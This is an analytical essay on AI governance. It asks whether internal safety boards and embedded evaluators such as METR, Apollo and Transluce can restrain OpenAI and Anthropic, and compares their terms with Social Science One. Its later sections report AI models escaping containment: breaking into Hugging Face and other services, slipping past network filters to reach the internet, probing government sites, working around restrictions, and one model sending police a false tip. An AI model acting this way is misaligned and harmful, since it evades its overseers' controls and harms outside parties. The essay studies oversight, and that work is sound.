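Biddle and colleagues want answers to be backed by evidence but do not specify how much, so a company could give a long answer about a committee whose decisions it ignores. Rosenbacke and colleagues set a higher standard. They think an answer should name the person who makes the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect and include a number that someone else can measure. It should also describe a stop that the company has either used or tested in front of independent observers. Until the company has done one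 of these, they write, the power to stop is "a claim, not a fact". They would rather a company admitted that it had never stopped anything than described a process. They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score. They consider it most informative to count how many decisions changed after someone challenged them.

Published rules cannot show whether an internal board restrains a company in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer 90% for having a management risk committee and 75% for its rules on when to proceed with a model, but 0% for assigning a named owner to each major risk. These scores help identify a gap in the developer's framework, but they are based on what the company has written down, and even full marks would not show that managers listen to the committee.

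### Designing a board that can refuse

Schuett and colleagues set out the choices a developer faces when it creates an ethics board and consider how each would affect the board's ability to reduce risks to society. The last column of the table lists the options that favour restraint, based on their discussion.

| Design question | Main options | What favours restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise directors; oversee releases and publications; support risk assessments; review risk management; interpret ethics principles; receive reports from whistleblowers | Authority over releases |
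| Legal structure | A separate legal entity with a contract, or a group within the company | A separate entity that managers cannot disband |
| Membership | Who appoints and removes members; their number, expertise, hours and pay | Members who choose their successors and are safe from dismissal over their decisions |
| Decision-making | The majority and quorum for a vote; who can call a meeting; whether decisions bind the company | Binding decisions, and the right to call urgent meetings |
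| Resources | Money from the company, a trust or philanthropists; sources of information; outside experts | Funding years in advance, and information that does not come through managers |

Schuett and colleagues decline to recommend a single design because the right choice depends on the company. If the aim is restraint, the most important question is whether the board's decisions are binding. A company can commit by contract to following its board, but the researchers point out that it could still break the contract and accept the legal liability. Rights attached to shares are usually easier to enforce. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has such rights, but they cover the choice of directors, not individual releases.

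A board's ability to restrain a company also depends on what happens if its members cannot agree. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring too large a majority can bias a board towards inaction. Inaction holds back a release that needs the board's approval, but lets it through if the board has to vote to stop it. OpenAI's agreement with California gives the committee the power to halt a release, which suggests that a divided or silent committee would not prevent one. Not For Private Gain describes the arrangement more generously, as "an effective approval right", but qualifies this with "supposedly".

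Job security for board members is probably the most important safeguard after the power to make binding decisions. Schuett and colleagues would let a company remove a member only for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. Without that protection, managers could respond to a board's refusal by replacing its members.

Members also need time and independent information. Managers can delay a report, leave things out or bury a problem in a long document, so Schuett and colleagues advise boards to combine several sources and get to know a few trusted employees. The boards they examined vary widely in resources. Meta's Oversight Board had an annual budget of $20 million, and the company funds it several years ahead through a trust. Axon's ethics board met officially twice a year, and the company paid each member $5,000 a year plus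 $5,000 per meeting attended.

A board's size and diversity have less to do with its power, but they affect which risks it notices. Famous members may find it easier to get senior managers' attention, but they also add what Schuett and colleagues call "glamor", which the company can use for public relations.

### What insiders can see

Even a well-designed external board knows only what is public and what the company chooses to share. Internal reviewers know whom to ask, and they can look at a model long before its release. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, and an outsider who sees only the finished product cannot influence them.

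The escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in 2026 supports this argument only in part. The company's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May, when few people outside could have known about it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Outsiders with less information sometimes notice what insiders miss. The academic Fabio Giglietto, for example, found the flaw in a dataset that Facebook's own staff had prepared.

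Insiders may also be unable to speak publicly. Biddle and colleagues cite a 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. An employee in that position needs someone inside the company with the authority to act, which is a good reason to let whistleblowers report to the board.

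### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's committee

Paul Christiano's decision to join the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026 is a recent test of the case for working from inside. In his statement, he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of people catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, mainly for two reasons. AI might soon take over AI research and greatly accelerate it, and developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they had done. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these figures were his personal judgement.

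Christiano joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He believed international coordination would eventually be necessary, but that a single developer could do a lot on its own, including slowing down.

He declined to endorse OpenAI's safety practices because he tried to offer the company his expertise without lending it his reputation, but he cannot fully control how others use his name. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". OpenAI may gain credibility from that description even if he never changes a decision. But the same credibility gives him influence, because if he resigned in protest, it would embarrass the company, and few people could replace him.

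Christiano still disagreed with the industry in public after joining OpenAI's board. In November he argued on a podcast that developers, including OpenAI, should stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security was too weak to prevent theft, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He now thought the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than 1%. He said he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people shared his view on algorithms, so his remarks are weak evidence of what the committee will do. It is also unclear whether the committee could order such a pause, since its clearest power is over releases.

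Christiano's appointment also weakens outside oversight. He remains a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies.

### When the pressure fades

The main objection to the theory is that if reviewers are powerful because outsiders care what they decide, they should lose that power when outsiders stop caring. Biddle and colleagues supply some evidence for this. Several technology companies created ethics offices, advertised them and later closed them, apparently without much disruption to the rest of the business, so those offices cannot have been central to the companies' work.

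Commercial pressure may last longer than public concern. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the eleven months to August 2026, Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion, many with commitments lasting years. A company with bills that large has a strong reason to keep releasing products, regardless of press coverage.

But public pressure can produce rules that outlast it. Whitmer credited campaigners with encouraging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stand up to OpenAI over its restructuring. The officials secured meetings with the company's senior staff four times a year and with the non-profit's board twice a year. OpenAI must also give them 21 days' notice of changes that might undermine their oversight, and they can sue if it breaks the agreements.

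Biddle and colleagues add that outsiders can renew the pressure by continuing to investigate companies' claims, which makes an ethics office more useful to managers who need good answers.

This argument is more convincing for some bodies than for others. OpenAI's committee is backed by legal agreements with attorneys general, and Anthropic's trust holds shares in the company. Google DeepMind's councils and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI depend mainly on company policy, which managers can change more easily. Even a legal agreement needs an official willing to enforce it, and attorneys general have many other cases.

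## The case that the pattern fits outside evaluators better

The 2023 study described companies that borrow trust from universities, which the public already respected for other reasons. A committee of employees can't lend a company trust in this way. Everyone on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works for OpenAI, so if the group approves a model, outsiders learn only that the company is satisfied with its own work. An outside organisation that a developer invites to check its models is a closer match for combinatorial data governance.

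This case is an interpretation of contracts, announcements and reports, not an established finding. The closest published argument is *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a newsletter essay about a plan to place staff of the evaluation group METR inside Anthropic. Gyges found the plan so implausible as a safeguard that it "looks like an attempt to evade oversight".

### Internal reviewers and the five features

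OpenAI keeps control of the model its Safety Advisory Group reviews, just as Facebook kept control of its data in Social Science One, the partnership that gave academics access to it. OpenAI owns the model, and its chief executive can reject the group's advice. The partnership's other features fit the group badly. OpenAI has not recruited an institution with its own standing, and the reviewers are leaders from different parts of the business, so they are not separate from it. The group also does little to spread accountability, because the public would blame OpenAI if a model the group had approved caused a disaster.

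The group might still protect OpenAI's reputation, but Meyer and Rowan's account of respectable procedures explains this better than the trust cushion does. The remedies also differ, because a committee that exists for show needs more power over decisions, while an outside body that lends its name to a company needs good access and the freedom to publish its findings.

Some bodies fall in between. Google's 2019 council included well-known academics, and Paul Christiano brings his own reputation to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. But an individual can offer only reputation and expertise, while an institution also has its own staff and methods and can continue its work if the company objects to one person.

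### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, tried something similar in 2016, when its health division appointed a panel of independent reviewers to scrutinise its work with British hospitals. Julian Huppert, a former Liberal Democrat MP, chaired the panel, and Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, was a member. The scandal over patient data that Ben Wagner described had begun when the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind records for Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury.

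DeepMind chose the reviewers. It did not pay them, but it gave them a budget to commission outside experts. The reviewers could question staff and publish an annual report, but they could not stop a project.

Their first report came out in July 2017, days after Britain's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free had broken the law when it shared the records. The reviewers criticised DeepMind's early efforts to engage the public and the lack of clarity in the original agreement. The security specialists they hired found only minor weaknesses. In their second report, in June 2018, they asked how far the health division could stay independent of Alphabet, Google's parent company. They also wanted DeepMind to explain clearly how it meant to make money from its health work, and warned that it could gain too much market power.

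In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. It closed the panel, saying that a structure designed for a British division was unlikely to suit a global one.

The reviewers' reports were too critical to be a whitewash, and for two years the public knew more about DeepMind's hospital contracts because of them. But the panel had no say in the reorganisation, even though it had raised the question of independence from Alphabet only five months earlier. DeepMind had created the panel voluntarily, so the company could end it when the business changed.

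### How evaluators moved inside

Most outside evaluators of advanced AI have tested models remotely, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because those problems arose much earlier in development. In an embedded assessment, by contrast, outside evaluators work inside the developer, with access to internal models, records or staff.

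Remote evaluators also had limited freedom to publish. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. One of the contract excerpts it released classed the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an evaluator who signed that contract would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers about its restrictions. METR worked under a similar limit in early 2026, when developers gave it access to their most capable internal models. Each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

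The first embedded assessments were small. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes two. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal systems. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly access data about the relevant infrastructure, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Even so, this kind of work has exposed gaps in how developers monitor their own AI agents.

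In September the chief executives of both companies promised to go further.

### METR at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. In a passage Gyges reproduces, Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

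Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the METR employees' conclusions. The company's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

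Anthropic gave a reasonable explanation for this approach. It says it wants to be publicly accountable, but some of what it knows would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can look at that information and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which shows how much the public may have to take on trust. Anthropic's right to redact was broad, covering any non-public information in the report. The company said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could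 help other developers move faster, which is credible because the report was about how to do AI research more quickly.

METR's role here resembles that of the senior scholars in Social Science One, who vouched for data that other academics could not check. Readers of the report have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. If people believe the conclusions, it is largely because they trust METR, though METR earned that trust by doing the work.

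However, the report was not good publicity for Anthropic. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI on its own, and some people responded by calling for new regulation. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

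Gyges had argued in September, before the team started, that METR was neither independent enough nor large enough to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

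A more serious objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic, while a bank examiner has legal powers and does not need the bank's goodwill. The suggestion that Anthropic is trying to evade oversight has less support, because the company let METR publish conclusions that led people to call for more regulation.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

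OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own task:

- **Apollo Research** planned to send six people for four months. They are to test whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.
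- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, and has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

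Goodfire is the least like an independent assessor. Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes many of the terms. He also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it.

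Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of its terms. Transluce's staff can use several OpenAI models and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests and many records from past training and testing. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want to check visitors who will see its most sensitive systems, though in principle it could use the same power to keep out a critic.

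Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and temporary workspace. A year earlier, OpenAI had offered to pay all its outside assessors, and some declined. It said payment never depended on the results.

The embedded assessors cannot talk freely with every employee. NPR reported that under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint about management might well give up at that point. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved.

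Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it, according to an Apollo statement that Mowshowitz quotes. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the system's records or if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how that limited the conclusions. The rule prevents an assessor from publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

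OpenAI can ask both organisations to remove confidential information from their reports. Apollo says the company cannot do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* that the principles OpenAI published in September also give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws, because early publication could help an attacker.

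Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about any such model, a further restriction that is harder to justify. The break-in at Hugging Face involved internal models, and Apollo and the GovAI researchers both argue for embedded assessment partly because models can be dangerous before release. Under this agreement, Transluce could find a serious problem in an internal model and be unable to tell the public.

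Transluce could, however, tell OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises this with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the committee, or contact the committee directly if that does not work. This is one of the better features of the agreement because it gives an understaffed committee information that does not come through managers.

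### Comparison with Social Science One

The table compares the embedded assessments with Social Science One. Its entry on control at OpenAI relies mainly on Transluce's terms, which may differ from the other assessors' terms.

| Feature | Social Science One | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits an institution with its own standing | Harvard, the Social Science Research Council and university ethics committees | METR, a non-profit | Three established evaluators and an interpretability company |
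| Separates ethical judgement from the making of profit | Committees judged academics' plans, not Facebook's business | METR studies Anthropic's own models and practices; managers decide what to do about the findings | Assessors study agreed safety questions; managers decide what to do about the findings |
| Keeps control of the asset | Facebook could deny each request for data | Anthropic grants broad access but can redact non-public information | OpenAI approves staff, decides on extra access and can request redactions |
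| Spreads accountability to others | Universities took on responsibility for misuse by their researchers | No announced transfer of legal responsibility | No announced transfer of legal responsibility |
| Limits damage to the company's reputation | Facebook launched it after the Cambridge Analytica scandal; nobody measured the effect | METR's first major findings after the announcement caused public concern | Altman promised access after the Hugging Face break-in; the terms have drawn criticism |

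The embedded assessments most resemble Social Science One in their recruitment of outside institutions. OpenAI's control also closely resembles Facebook's, because assessors must ask for anything beyond the agreed access, much as academics had to ask for each dataset. Anthropic controls what METR can publish more than what METR can see.

The biggest difference is that the university committees in Social Science One reviewed academics' plans, whereas METR, Apollo and Transluce examine the developers themselves. An honest report from any of these evaluators could therefore embarrass the developer, which an ethics committee's approval of a research proposal could not.

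The pattern also fits poorly on accountability, since neither AI developer has announced anything like the responsibility that Facebook's contracts placed on universities. A company whose model caused harm could still defend itself in public by pointing out that respected evaluators had examined the model. That defence would probably be weaker if the evaluators had published a list of what they had not been allowed to see.

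In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it invited outside experts to test its models partly to "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reported that the company has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate advanced models and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting groups like Apollo. If so, the assessors' reputations are helping OpenAI argue against regulation. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, has also argued for a federal framework built on safety cases, according to Constantin.

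### Altman's September pledge

On 12 September Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the public, and Anthropic had already made a similar commitment. Critics say that the agreements OpenAI announced two months later fall well short of this promise, and Transluce, one of the assessors, states that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee.

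Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thought talking to staff was important because "they help you find your blind spots". Michael Wagner noticed the same problem at Meta, where academics had what he called "independence by permission" and did not always know which data to ask for.

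Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, so he knew what such work requires, though he also had reason to be angry with the company. Mowshowitz also concluded that OpenAI still had not kept the promise. He noted that the company presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord, and did not mention Altman's promise.

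The dispute escalated in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had taken the assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to examine training, testing and internal use. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the agreed terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale argued in a memo that Apollo had too little access to assess the claims it was supposed to test.

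Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, according to Faisal. He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision in public while the two sides were still negotiating. They may yet agree on broader access, but they should have agreed more closely on the programme's scope before announcing it. Social Science One had a comparable problem when Facebook left scholars with approved projects waiting for data.

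The critics are right on the narrow question of whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues, had no access to internal messages and needed permission for each new set of records would not have ordinary employee access.

### What the assessors can say about their limits

OpenAI's defence is that the programme is new. It told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The claim about standards is too strong, because the AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for the conditions that evaluators work under, and Transluce will use it to document this pilot. But Transluce and OpenAI do intend to do a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

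A better argument is that the assessors can publish the limits they worked under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. This is a real change from the 2025 contract terms.

These rights make it harder for OpenAI to gain more trust than its openness deserves. If assessors report that they could not examine how a model is used inside the company, readers know not to treat the report as evidence that such use is safe. Apollo's complaint in December is an early example of an assessor objecting instead of quietly lending its name. The European advisers to Social Science One did the same over Facebook's delays, though only after well over a year.

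Transluce takes no payment, which removes an obvious reason to go easy on OpenAI. It still has something to lose, because it hopes to embed its evaluators at more AI developers and OpenAI will decide whether to invite it back. The Safety and Security Committee will see everything Transluce finds, but the public will learn what was in the unpublished part only if the committee acts on it openly. The arrangement may well make OpenAI safer, but outsiders would have little way to confirm it.

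Mowshowitz argued that people should welcome the programme, because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but should also point out that it breaks a promise. This is fair, but the programme's main weakness is that it is voluntary, so OpenAI can narrow it.

### What would make an assessment meaningful

Charnock and colleagues published their paper on 21 September, before either company had announced its terms, so it gives a standard that nobody designed to flatter or embarrass one of them. They recommend that:

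- evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers;
- the developer grant requests for more information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and share that reason with the evaluators;
- assessments run continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes;
- evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, including recommendations that the developer has not yet addressed;
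- the developer have only a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators say whether redactions matter to their conclusions;
- a senior employee be formally accountable for the developer's response, and the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt.

Anthropic comes closer to this than OpenAI does. It has promised ongoing access, and METR's team can work across internal systems in a way that Transluce cannot. The October redactions are harder to judge. METR disclosed how the redactions affected its report, as the GovAI researchers advise, but a right to withhold any non-public information is broader than those researchers recommend.

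OpenAI's pilots follow the advice on explaining redactions, and Transluce's agreement provides a route to the board committee, but the pilots are short. The GovAI researchers accept periodic reviews only until continuous assessment is possible, because AI is changing too quickly for a single review to stay accurate. A six-week assessment that begins in December cannot show whether OpenAI will fix what the assessors find, or whether a later model will have the same problem.

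The researchers want every assessment to cover at least how well developers monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. They argue that outsiders can assess all three now, but need employee-like access to do it properly. Later assessments could also check the models' security and whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. That would begin to address the criticism in the 2023 study that ethics reviewers judge individual projects but not the business behind them.

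Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may worry that assessors will uncover improprieties that carry legal or reputational risks. They suggest managing this partly through clear procedures for publication and redaction. A company could abuse such procedures to hide embarrassing facts, so they insist that evaluators keep editorial control and that developers never redact a finding just because it is unfavourable.

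Evaluators may have access and write good reports and still change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions about development. The GovAI researchers would have evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, though they do not propose giving evaluators a veto over releases. As the practice matures, they want particularly serious concerns to go to a government body if the company's own governance has failed to deal with them. The law already requires nuclear plants and banks to admit inspectors, so those inspectors do not depend on the company for an invitation.

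## Whether reviewers have stopped projects, and what happened when they objected

AI developers have paused training, delayed releases and cut off their models' internet access on safety grounds, mostly in 2026. It is much harder to find out whether reviewers caused any of these decisions. An internal board that can restrain a company should win some arguments over things managers want to do, whereas one that mainly protects the company's reputation should rarely win. The table lists the main cases, including several in which review failed or came too late.

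| When | What happened | Who decided | What seems to have prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India | Microsoft | It did not wait for a joint safety board |
| April 2025 | OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it | OpenAI | Good test scores, then complaints from users |
| July 2025 | OpenAI delayed a model with downloadable weights | OpenAI; Sam Altman announced it | A wish for more safety tests |
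| Reported August 2025 | Meta approved rules allowing "sensual" chatbot conversations with children | Legal, policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist | Unknown; Meta removed the passages after questions from Reuters |
| June 2026 | The US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 | US government | Security concerns |
| Reported July 2026 | OpenAI paused staff access to a model built for long tasks | OpenAI | Failures during internal use |
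| July–August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in and tests of GPT-6 Astra |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI delayed Astra and limited access to its hacking abilities | OpenAI | Its safety framework |
| September–October 2026 | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | OpenAI | A model reached the internet during training |
| October 2026 | Anthropic suspended live internet access in internal evaluations | Anthropic | Claude's unintended actions on real websites |

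### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI gave two reasons for its summer pause, and they applied at different times. The first was an accident in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. As an emergency response, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. On 7 August, after testing Astra, it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The company's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

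The Astra decision is good evidence that a written rule can restrain a developer. OpenAI had described the threshold long before any model reached it. When tests suggested that Astra had reached it, the company slowed a product it wanted to sell and later wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The decision is weaker evidence about reviewers, because OpenAI's announcements about Astra and the pause mention neither its Safety Advisory Group nor the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI was also under other pressure to pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models had broken into four other services as well as Hugging Face. Employees were worried too, and 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by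 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company later dismissed. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its reviewers would have secured the pause without this support.

In August, OpenAI gave its staff more power to stop an activity. If its monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and no committee has to meet first.

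A month later, the arrangement worked only in part. On 20 September, an experimental model was practising a research task and was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot for help. An alert went out within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody stopped the run by hand until about two and a half hours after that, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI abandoned that model's training and planned to start a new run.

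OpenAI then widened the stop to all training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. Its reasoning is clearer here than in August because it had written down its assumptions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes a passage from the company's incident report, which explained that the safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The incident proved this assumption wrong, so the argument for continuing no longer held. A reviewer with a document like this can point to the assumption that proved false and does not have to persuade managers that a danger feels serious.

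Publicity may have influenced the wider pause. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, while politicians and technology experts were pressing AI developers to slow down (Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but the incident report describes two separate decisions, first to stop the faulty run and later to pause everything else. The first came five days before the bad press, so publicity is a more plausible influence on the second.

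The pause helped OpenAI find weaknesses that would have been easy to miss if training had resumed as soon as engineers fixed the original gap. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

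### Releases that developers delayed or narrowed

OpenAI both delayed and restricted Astra's release. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate users. OpenAI also published results from a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI did not say how much of that improvement came from the extra weeks.

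OpenAI still put Astra on sale knowing that it was harder to monitor. Developers can often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and OpenAI's own documentation describes Astra as harder to monitor in this way (Koch 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Two days before the release, OpenAI's chief scientist had said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, had investigated why monitoring had become harder. OpenAI may have been right that Astra's other protections made up for this, but it published no advice from its reviewers on the point, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone recommended waiting.

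In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, because of security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). An internal board should not get credit for a restriction that a government requested, although the board's tests might have helped officials see the risk.

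In July 2025 Altman delayed OpenAI's first openly downloadable language model in years, saying the company needed to run more safety tests. A company cannot recall such a model once people have copies. OpenAI's researchers deliberately retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and the Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that the retrained model did not reach the High threshold. OpenAI released the model in August. In this case the group's view that the release could go ahead is public, but Altman did not say whether the group had asked for the delay.

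OpenAI has also restricted a model before the public could use it. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company reported that a few employees trying out a model trained to work on long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused their access while it built better tests. Even independent reviewers would have missed the problem if they had relied only on the earlier tests.

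Anthropic at first suggested that it did not need measures like OpenAI's, arguing in August that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). On 9 October it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, usually by working around a restriction. Fortune described a July case in which a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

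The suspension was narrower than OpenAI's pause because Anthropic did not stop training. It also came late for the Philadelphia police, who complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the false tip. It is unclear whether Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, its other managers or the staff who run the tests proposed the suspension.

### When review failed or came too late

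In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of their models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that, according to colleagues, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had run small trials with an early version that the board had not reviewed.

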